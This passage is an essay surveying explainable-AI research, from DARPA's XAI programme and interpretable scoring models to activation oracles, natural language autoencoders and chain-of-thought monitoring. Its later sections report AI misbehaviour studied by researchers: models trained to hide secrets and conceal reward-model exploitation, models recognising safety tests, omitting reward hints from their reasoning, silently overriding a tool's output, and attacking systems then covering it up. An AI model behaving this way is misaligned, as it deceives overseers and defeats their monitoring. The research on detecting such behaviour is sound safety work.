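If it worked, it would generalize across audiences but not across tasks. Someone who knows gorillas has to supply the notes, and someone has to foresee that labelling a person as a gorilla is the mistake to rule out. A truck classifier would need new notes on features such as axles, and someone would have to foresee different mistakes, such as confusing ambulances with trucks.

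The audiences are also harder to separate than the schemes suggest. Preece and colleagues count four communities, while Tomsett and colleagues count six roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, has five groups, and that when Hoffman and colleagues interviewed people about their needs, the groups were not always clearly distinct. For instance, a judge who consults a bail prediction both operates the system and makes the decision. It may therefore be safer to design an explanation around the question it needs to answer than around the user's job title.

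### DARPA's programme

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 for one audience, the end user who depends on a system's recommendations and has to act on them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed what this user should be able to find out: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors.

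There were two kinds of test problem. In data analytics, an analyst reviews what a system has found in a large amount of video and other data and decides which items to report. The example on the slide was a pair of trucks at a loading point. In autonomy, an operator reviews what a drone did on simulated missions and decides which tasks to give it next.

Gunning hoped for results that would carry over from one project to another, and told bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project". Teams could propose their own problems for the first phase. In the second, an independent evaluator would set common problems for all the teams, and these might grow into an open international competition.

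DARPA's explainable AI programme started in May 2017 with 11 development teams and a twelfth, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to work on the psychology of explanation. That November, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) still listed only candidates for the common test problems, including answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, strategy games and vehicle control. By 2019, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) described a second phase in which the developers and the evaluator would select the problems together, so the plan for a common test seems to have loosened.

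Meanwhile the teams had spread out. One worked on cooking videos and laboratory procedures, another on simulated drone flights, and a third on posts from Twitter and Facebook. Their explanations varied as much as their problems:

- Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its software could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both.
- Rutgers University explained a classifier's decision by picking the training examples most likely to teach a user how the classifier behaves.
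- Charles River Analytics ran experiments on a trained model, built a second model of its causes and effects, and turned that into a narrative.

The evaluation was more uniform because the Naval Research Laboratory, as evaluator, gave the teams a template with four conditions. Users worked with the explainable system and its explanations, the same system without explanations, the system with partial explanations, or a standard system that could not explain itself. Testing the same system without explanations supplies the comparison that the anaesthetists' study lacked. The condition with the standard system checks whether a team had made its model worse to make it explainable.

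Gunning and Aha list five things to measure besides the model's accuracy: the quality of the explanation judged against set criteria, the user's satisfaction, the user's ability to predict what the system would do in new situations, the user's performance of the task, and whether the user knows when not to trust the system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the psychology team's review, adds that an evaluator has to measure how the person and the machine perform together, because neither score is enough alone. It also warns that experiments often leave users to explain the system to themselves without anyone noticing.

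About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, some 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. In July 2021, Turek summarised the findings for DARPA in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and were most useful when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Most of these conditions depend on the task and the user, so the findings support the task-by-task view fairly directly.

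One result shows why the five measures had to be separate. Rutgers and GE Healthcare gave radiologists example-based explanations from a system that detects collapsed lungs. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had apparently learned about the software from the explanations. That knowledge would help someone decide whether to rely on the software, but it is different from better diagnosis.

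Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aim as a portfolio of techniques from which later designers could choose. The programme did not seek a single solution for everyone, and its managers did not report one. Turek distinguishes between developers, who use explanations to refine a system, service members, who use them to make decisions, and regulators, who need to know that the decisions meet policy. These groups also become involved at different points between the first prototype and the review after a mission. Researchers at Oregon State University, one of the 11 teams, compared four combinations of explanations and found that some had strengths but none was clearly the best.

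### Rudin's argument for readable models

All these teams assumed that an explainable model might be less accurate. The programme's best-known chart shows learning techniques along a falling slope, from deep learning, which is accurate but hard to explain, to decision trees, which are easier to explain but less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units, though Gunning and Aha do call it "notional". Rudin argues that for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models that are either too complicated for anyone to follow or commercial secrets.

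A scoring system illustrates the benefit of building a readable model for a particular task. Suppose the army stops classifying photographs and instead scores vehicles from a short written report. The points below are invented, but in a real system a training procedure would choose them from data.

| Entry in the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Three or more axles | +2 |
| Longer than 7 metres | +1 |
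| Covered cargo bed | +1 |
| Civilian markings | −2 |

A formula then turns the total *s* into a probability that the vehicle is a military truck:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2 - s}}$$

A total of 4 gives 88%, 3 gives 73%, 2 gives 50% and 0 gives 12%. A vehicle with three axles, a length of 8 metres, a tarpaulin and no markings scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, or 88%. Without the tarpaulin it would score 3, or 73%. If the analyst had overlooked a haulage company's logo, the correct score would be 2, or 50%.

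The commander can work all of this out by hand, and no one has to choose background data. The card also correctly shows what the output would be if something changed, which SHAP fails to do. The commander can see that the card has no entry for location, and so knows to weigh separately a report that the vehicle is standing at a hospital's delivery entrance.

Rudin's real example of such an omission is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but many may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 4% of cards that have four entries.

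Critics of explaining a black box after the fact argue that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and that a user can't tell where. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can give a false reason. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so ProPublica's model could track the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

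This argument works against explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's weighted sums or a small tree fitted to a network. It doesn't work against statements that are true but partial, such as "Without the tarpaulin, the output falls from 0.90 to 0.40" for the truck classifier. Rudin separately objects that partial explanations can omit so much that they explain nothing. In one example, the saliency map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one for why it might show a flute.

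### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model is necessarily less accurate, and has good evidence for structured data. A machine-made list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The real improvements came when the researchers could read a model, notice a problem in the data, and fix it. After several rounds of this, their most accurate models were simple ones. A readable model can therefore end up more accurate, at least when people keep working on the data.

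*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule Rudin drew from this, that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. According to the review, institutions following this rule would rarely if ever use a black box. That seems right, because it is very hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Requiring developers only to make a serious attempt at a readable model first would be much less demanding. Rudin thinks the main obstacle to readable models is commercial, since a company can't easily charge for each use of three short rules.

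But both of those examples start from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or the age of a cable. The truck card has the same advantage only because someone has already counted the axles. Counting them in a photograph would again require a network. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and claims only that developers can build some forms of readability into an image model without losing accuracy, which is much weaker than being able to check a card by hand.

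Readable models are even harder to build for language, because there is no short list of columns to start from. Preece and colleagues cite two sources, one a House of Lords committee, that considered full transparency unrealistic for anything but small models. Rudin holds that readability has no all-purpose definition, since a form that suits one field may be useless in another. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for a general-purpose model to be readable.

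### Large models that are readable by design

Some researchers have still tried to make large language models intrinsically interpretable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts their attempts by five design principles, including aligning a model's internals with human concepts, dividing the model into explicit modules, and keeping its internal representations sparse.

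The most ambitious recent attempt, Steerling-8B, takes the first route. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this language model from the company Guide Labs, which has about eight billion parameters. It builds on the concept bottleneck, a design in which a network must first convert its input into concepts people have named, such as "three axles", and then compute its answer from those concepts.

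Madsen and colleagues first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text, but none existed. Their software tagged millions of documents and merged hundreds of millions of tags into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before the output. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts, plus a remainder for whatever those concepts do not cover. A user who sees that an unwanted concept is strongly influencing an answer can turn that concept down and run the model again.

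The design also makes it easier to choose a replacement for a removed feature. Steerling-8B was trained to restore masked words, so it has a learned representation of "no information here". Masking a word therefore gives the model a kind of input that was common in its training, unlike covering part of a photograph with a grey patch, which gives an image model an input unlike those it was trained on.

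On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison mixes the effects of the concept layer and of less training. To separate them, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Their measures of readability also improved as the models grew, with more of each prediction passing through named concepts rather than the remainder.

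This is the best evidence so far against the trade-off in DARPA's chart, and it concerns language, which Rudin's own examples don't cover. But the exact sum covers only the last step. The concept layer holds 4% of the parameters and an ordinary network holds nearly all the rest, so a user can see that the concept "military vehicle" raised a word's score but can't follow how the network computed that concept. Steerling-8B also traces outputs back to words in the input and to training data, but these traces are not calculations that a person could check.

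The other limit is the vocabulary of concepts, which Madsen and colleagues drew from web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic prose before anyone had a particular use in mind. An intelligence analyst may need a distinction that is missing from the list, say between a truck carrying ammunition and the same truck carrying rations. The influence of that distinction would then end up in the remainder or under a neighbouring concept. Adding the missing concepts for each field would be task-specific work, but much less of it than building a separate model. If the results hold for larger models, they undercut the idea that every readable model has to be built for a specific task.

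### The cost when one model does everything

DARPA's figures give a rough idea of what it costs to build explanations task by task. Gunning expected each team to need between $800,000 and $2 million a year, or between $3.2 million and $8 million over the four years. For that, a team produced and tested explanations for a handful of problems. Routine work would be far cheaper than this research, but even if each task cost a hundredth of a team's four-year total, a thousand tasks would cost between $32 million and $80 million. The total would be higher if each task had several audiences, and much of the cost would recur whenever the developer replaced the model.

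Cost may be a smaller problem than not knowing the tasks in advance. An army that buys a truck classifier knows what task the classifier will perform, but users of a general-purpose language model choose the task with each prompt. On the same day, an analyst might ask it to count vehicles, translate an intercepted message and compare two informants' reports. Testing its explanations for counting doesn't show how good its explanations for translation are, and nobody can list next month's requests. Chaszczewicz argues against general methods because they can't be tested on every task, but the same problem counts against task-by-task testing when the model itself is general.

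Defenders of the view can respond in two ways. One is to restrict a general model's high-stakes uses, the only ones Rudin's rule covers. An institution could approve a few of these uses, test the explanations for each, and forbid the rest. This is workable, but the institution would lose much of what makes a general model worth having.

The other option is to have the general model fill in the card. It reads the photograph and enters three axles, 8 metres, a tarpaulin and no markings, and the card's points then determine the result. The network's reading of the photograph remains opaque, but the analyst can look at the picture and count the axles, which is much easier than judging whether a heat map is faithful. This arrangement suits any decision that depends on a few entries a person can check. It doesn't suit translating a message or summarising the day's footage, because the output can't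 be reduced to such entries.

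## The case for a general explainer that puts a model's internal activity into words

Users can give a language model a different task with each prompt, so its developers can't prepare an explanation for every task. They might instead train an explainer, a second language model that reads the first one's activations and describes them in ordinary words. They would train it once, and people could then ask it whatever they needed to know. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a language model reports from two informants, and the model rates the first as more reliable. The analyst could ask the explainer what the model had inferred about the second informant, and later ask the same explainer about a doubtful translation.

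The activations are a sensible place to look because whatever the model works out about the informants has to pass through them before it can affect the rating. Trained researchers still have to interpret the results of earlier tools for reading activations, such as the pattern dictionaries that Lim and colleagues studied. Many more people could understand results in plain language. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because developers can't fully set limits on what their models will do. A general explainer might help with many of those uses at once.

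### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues started from LatentQA, a method that Pan and colleagues published in 2024 for training a language model to answer questions about activations. Researchers had used it for narrow purposes, such as finding out what a model had inferred about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a generalist that could also handle questions unlike those in its training. Each of their oracles begins as a copy of the model it will explain, known as the target. To question it, a researcher

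1. runs the target on a text, such as the two informants' reports,
2. records the activations for one or more tokens at a chosen layer, where each token has a vector, a list of thousands of numbers,
3. writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer's number, one placeholder character for each vector, and a question such as "Does the model consider the second informant unreliable?", and
4. runs the oracle on that prompt, adding the recorded vectors to its own activations at the placeholders, just after its second layer.

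The addition follows a simple formula:

$$h'_i = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, *v* is the vector from the target, and the double bars mean a vector's length. The formula stretches or shrinks *v* to the length of *h* and adds the two. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a *v* of (0, 20) becomes (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). A *v* of (0, 2) would give the same sum. The oracle can therefore accept vectors from any layer, or even the difference between two models' activations, without a separate adjustment for each source. However, this scaling discards the original length of *v*.

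Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of training data:

- **Hidden instructions.** The target has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions about the assistant's tone or constraints.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** The oracle receives activations from a text and says, for instance, whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. Seven existing datasets supplied the questions.
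- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 tokens and writes out up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Nobody has to label anything, so any collection of text can provide more examples.

Together these made about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one specialised processor for a model with eight billion parameters, and the equivalent of 90 hours for a model with 70 billion.

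### Tests on tasks unlike the training

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the oracles could do more than these exercises, using models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text the models read. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second test, a model received instructions in code, followed them and refused to reveal them. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, before those models were trained to keep secrets.

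The older methods needed hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps, whereas the oracle needed only one question, though Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of each question and kept the one that worked better on separate prompts. An even simpler method, which read no activations, beat the oracle in one of the three secret-keeping tests. It made the secret-keeping model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

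Another test used models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received only the difference between each model's activations before and after that training. It scored 2 out of 5, meaning it helped an automated auditor identify the subject of the training but not notice that the advice was bad. An earlier method did equally well, but only after about 100 tuning runs. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so it isn't clear that a higher score was possible.

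In such tests, an oracle might reconstruct the text that produced the activations and answer from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name, so the facts couldn't have come from the text. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. But the open models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so reading activations is a poor substitute for questioning a model that is willing to answer.

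For a general explainer, the effect of varied training matters more than any one of these scores. The oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of data in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. Variety helped even when the amount of data was fixed at 400,000 examples, with an oracle trained on all three kinds beating one trained on the first two on most measures. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still. If that trend holds, developers could extend an explainer to new tasks by adding to its training data, without designing a new explanation for each.

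### A better training recipe

Early users of the oracles found them frustrating. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and specific answers sometimes included invented details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to training on questions about hidden instructions. The answers to many of these questions probably can't be recovered from the activations, so training on them may reward guessing.

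Their replacement uses the target's own written reasoning. Another language model cuts a passage of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The question has to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that half. To answer it, the oracle has to detect where the target's reasoning was heading.

Bauer and colleagues also had the oracle read five neighbouring layers at once, trained it on text the target had written instead of web pages, and doubled the strength of the injected vectors. (In the example above, doubling would give (3, 14) instead of (3, 9).) On their own benchmark, where chance scores 0, the new questions alone raised the result from 0.244 to 0.310, and all four changes together raised it to 0.435. Answers became more specific, which at first made invented details more common because the oracle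 was making more claims that could be wrong. Invented details then declined as the other changes took effect.

Despite these figures, Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal and the gain in ease of use substantial. In a result that favours task-by-task explanation, they also found that oracles given extra training on a set of narrow tasks never did better than linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to answer one question, such as whether the model is flattering the user. Anyone who knows the question in advance may therefore be better off with a probe, which also takes far less compute to run. The oracle is more useful for questions nobody foresaw, such as why a model suddenly abandoned a line of reasoning.

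### Explanations without a question

An oracle's answers cover only what people think to ask, and the wording of a question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that needs no question. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model being explained. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor then predicts the original vector from those passages alone. The reconstruction will usually be poor if the passages omit something important, so researchers can use its accuracy to score the explanation without a human judge.

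Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\|h - R(z)\|^2\bigr]$$

where *h* is the original vector, *z* is the text that the verbaliser wrote about it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\bigr]}$$

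The denominator is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average vector, *h̄*. That guess scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions from text missed at least a fifth of the variation.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to mean anything. Two models could reconstruct vectors very well through a code that people can't read, and in early trials the text from some runs did turn into gibberish while the scores rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both models on these descriptions, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and then trained them on reconstruction. The initial training made the text readable,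 but the explanations start out as one model's guesses about another, and the researchers accept that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

Two kinds of test suggest that the words' ordinary meaning carries information. In one, researchers reworded the explanations, shuffled their order or translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the words had been a private code, these changes would probably have made the reconstructions fail.

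The other kind changed what the target did. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. The explanation also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Such confabulations, fluent statements that nothing in the model or its input supports, are common enough that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes in the explanations and distrust single details.

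### What the explanations revealed in audits

The language-switching case is probably the best argument for explanations that don't depend on someone asking a question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, and before any obvious clue in the prompt, as though the model had identified the user as really a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training data had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they searched for it. An analyst using an oracle would have had to think to ask whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

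In another case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out its own answer before it called the tool. A separate technique, which traces how internal patterns contribute to an output, supported that account. The model was right here, but a commander using a decision-support system would want to know if it had replaced a sensor's reading with its own estimate.

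Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that models recognise safety tests, since a model might behave better in a test than in use. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and checked whether the explanation for any of them described the situation as an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, at least one explanation did so in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

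The researchers could not directly observe whether a model had recognised a test, so they made test prompts more realistic and found that signs of recognition became less frequent or stayed the same. When they pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the signs became more or less frequent accordingly. These checks make it likely that the explanations track something real, but 26% is still not a measurement of how often the model recognised the test.

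The most demanding trial was an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study that listed 52 flaws in the software that scores language models during training. It had then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. A second Claude model acted as auditor and could talk to the first and use tools. The auditor won if it discovered that the odd behaviours all exploited known flaws in the scoring.

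Without access to the training data, auditors with the new explanations won between 12% and 15% of the time, and auditors without them less than 3%, as Anthropic reports. This is a clear improvement on earlier tools, which had needed the training data to succeed, but most audits still failed. Several details in the paper also limit the result:

- The explanations helped auditors find the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.
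- Some auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, which included the invented study. They did well without the explanations, which gave them no further benefit. The explanations did help auditors who could search all the training data.
- When the researchers read a later layer, the explanations named individual flaws but not the motive behind them.
- Another Claude model graded the audits. Its rubric extended an older one to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, a reasonable change that also favours this method.

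People are supposed to train a general explainer once and use it for everything, but its results depend on the layer, so someone still has to know which layer to examine.

The computation required is another obstacle. Reading one activation produces about 500 tokens of text, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token document would produce about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer than that impractical. Reconstruction training for a 27-billion-parameter model took 576 processor-hours (16 processors for a day and a half), several times as much as training the oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model.

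Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to combine the two methods by training verbalisers to answer questions, so that one explainer could both give information unprompted and respond to queries. These verbalisers did better than an oracle with no preparation, but a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the preceding text, often worked about as well. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. If the analyst got a doubtful answer about the second informant, it might partly reflect how the question was worded.

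### Asking the model for its own reasons

Reading what the model itself writes would take the analyst much less work. Many language models now produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that precedes the answer. It requires no access to activations and already covers every task the model performs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw monitoring this reasoning as an unusual opportunity to catch models that intend to misbehave. They also warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and that developers could lose the opportunity through the way they build later models.

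A model's written reasoning is another of its outputs and need not match what produced the answer. The model might write that it preferred the first informant's report because it was more detailed, when it was actually swayed by the second informant's poor spelling. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint, such as "Hint: B", to a multiple-choice question. If the answer changes, the hint caused the change. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning left out hints that had changed their answers.

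Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Small changes to the prompt changed the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

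Newer models seem to be making the problem worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes sense, because a model has to write out its reasoning only when it can't do the work internally, and that may be true of fewer tasks as models improve.

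Even so, written reasoning is not clearly worse than an explainer. Bauer and colleagues found that in many settings, though not all, people could learn as much by reading it as by questioning an oracle. In one safety test, in which a model has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the explanations of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. (They had sampled 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and the relevant passage was short.)

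An oracle that read the activations for the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5 at explaining why a model was about to backtrack in the middle of a problem. The model itself scored lower when asked the same question with the full text available. The oracle scored 1.26 when it read just the last token's activations. Even 2.10 is low for anyone who has to rely on the explanation.

### Training a model to describe its own computations

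If models are poor at describing what drives their answers, perhaps they can learn to do it better. Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of experiments on themselves. One experiment removes a hint from a question and records whether the answer changes, and to what. In another, while the model completes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The researchers know the result of each experiment, so they can mark the model's predictions right or wrong, which is rarely possible with explanations.

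The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B, an open model, was exactly right.

| Experiment on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | 5% | 54% | 64% |
| Removing a hint | 9% | 58% | 83% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. After training, it predicted its own behaviour better than a different model of the same size did. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals and can learn to describe them.

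A model's advantage in explaining itself was larger when the explainer had to describe activations directly. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the score measured how well a description predicted which other text would produce similar activity, with 100 as perfect. The target's own trained copy scored 50, its close predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 49, and Qwen3-8B, from a different company, scored 21. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 34, even after the researchers had trained a layer to translate between the two models' activations. Similarity to the target mattered more than the explainer's ability, so an army that changed its model supplier would need a new explainer.

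Instead of relying on a trained explainer, an analyst can run an experiment. To find out whether the second informant's spelling mattered, the analyst can correct it and submit both reports again. Bilodeau and colleagues proposed this remedy for attribution, and it works whether or not the model can describe itself. A trained explainer is more useful when there are too many possible experiments to run, because it can suggest which are worth trying. Li and colleagues similarly write that such descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios".

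### Why two interpretability teams changed their aims

All these explainers give up a long-standing goal of interpretability research, which was to take a network apart into components that people could understand and then describe how those components produced its behaviour. Such an account would explain every task the model performed because it would cover the whole model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle is a black box that answers questions about another black box. It can report a secret word stored in the target model without showing how the target uses it, and nobody can follow the steps between the activation and the oracle's answer.

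Both of the best-known teams working towards this have changed course, Google DeepMind's first. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that the team had spent the previous year moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. The team now chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described using test tasks on present-day models as stand-ins for the problems that matter.

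Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, and now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was proving tractable. The team also had urgent work, because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Written reasoning was becoming less useful as evidence, so it became more important to inspect activations directly.

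According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that is often wrong can still be useful if someone investigates its alarms and other safeguards catch what it misses. A commander or judge who receives a single explanation of a single output usually has no one to investigate it and no other safeguards.

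The change of aims supports the view that a general explainer is the most promising route, since the people who tried hardest to explain models completely now put more effort into approximate methods that work today. It is weaker evidence that such an explainer would serve everyone. Both teams chose their new priorities to make AI systems safer, and their tools are for researchers who can spend days following up a lead, which is a different task from explaining a decision to the person it affects.

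### Evidence from language models only

These explainers have been tested only on language models, not on image classifiers, radars, other sensors or weapons, so the truck classifier from the earlier examples is no easier to understand.

The methods may also be hard to transfer. An oracle or a verbaliser starts as a copy of its target, which works because the target can already write. A copy of the truck classifier could only classify images, so researchers would have to train a separate language model to read the classifier's activations. Li and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult. Qwen3-8B did badly on Llama's activations although both are language models, and a network that has processed only photographs probably differs from Qwen even more than Llama does. The reconstruction score could in principle apply to any vector, but researchers would first need descriptions of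 what a classifier's activations might represent, in place of the guesses that Claude wrote about text.

The army could avoid some of this by using a language model that also accepts images, since the model being explained could then write. The studies above did not, however, test explanations of how such a model processes a photograph. The army would also need access to the model's activations. A supplier that offers its model only as an online service normally returns text but not activations, so the analyst could only read the model's written reasoning, or change the input and ask again.

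## The case for testing and trained teams over explanations

According to the fourth view, operators mostly need to know what a model does, not why. An analyst can learn what it does by changing the input and running it again. Thorough testing and long practice with one machine would teach operators when to rely on it, and explanations of its outputs would add little.

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat explainability as a factor in using autonomous weapons responsibly. The philosopher Wood thinks people risk overrating it. He agrees that engineers who know why a system acted can train it faster and trace its faults sooner. But soldiers who take the system into battle have to predict what it will do, and Wood argues that explanations are a poor way to learn this.

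### Weapons and missions with no use for explanations

Wood defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, and militaries have had such weapons for decades. Some anti-tank munitions detect heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. The guns that defend ships against missiles identify threats mainly by speed and heading. None of this requires AI, and soldiers learn in ordinary weapons training when such weapons work and when they don't.

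Other systems use AI whose decisions nobody can follow, but in roles where this does little harm. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed human pilots in several respects. Wood considers their decisions almost certainly opaque, but sees little chance of a targeting mistake in close combat between fighter jets.

That leaves opaque systems in roles where mistakes matter. Suppose the army sends out an unsupervised drone to find and strike trucks. No one would read an explanation during the flight. Before the flight, the software could explain only its decisions in hypothetical cases, and the drone might meet a truck from any angle, in any light and at any temperature. Wood argues that a list of explanations covering every combination would be too long to use, while a shorter list might leave out the combination that causes the mistake.

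This last step seems too quick, because it considers only explanations of single decisions. A global explanation, such as "The classifier relies heavily on the ground around the vehicle," can be short enough for a briefing, and a commander who read it might cancel the mission after a snowfall. Explanations may also be useless during an unwatched mission, but that is no reason to think the mission is safe. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the arguments against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

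### Predicting a system without understanding it

Wood's argument depends on separating predictability from understandability, which people often conflate. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls a system predictable if it does what people expect and understandable if they can follow its reasons. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can say what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A classifier that always labels ambulances as trucks is therefore predictable, and a unit that knows this can avoid using it near hospitals.

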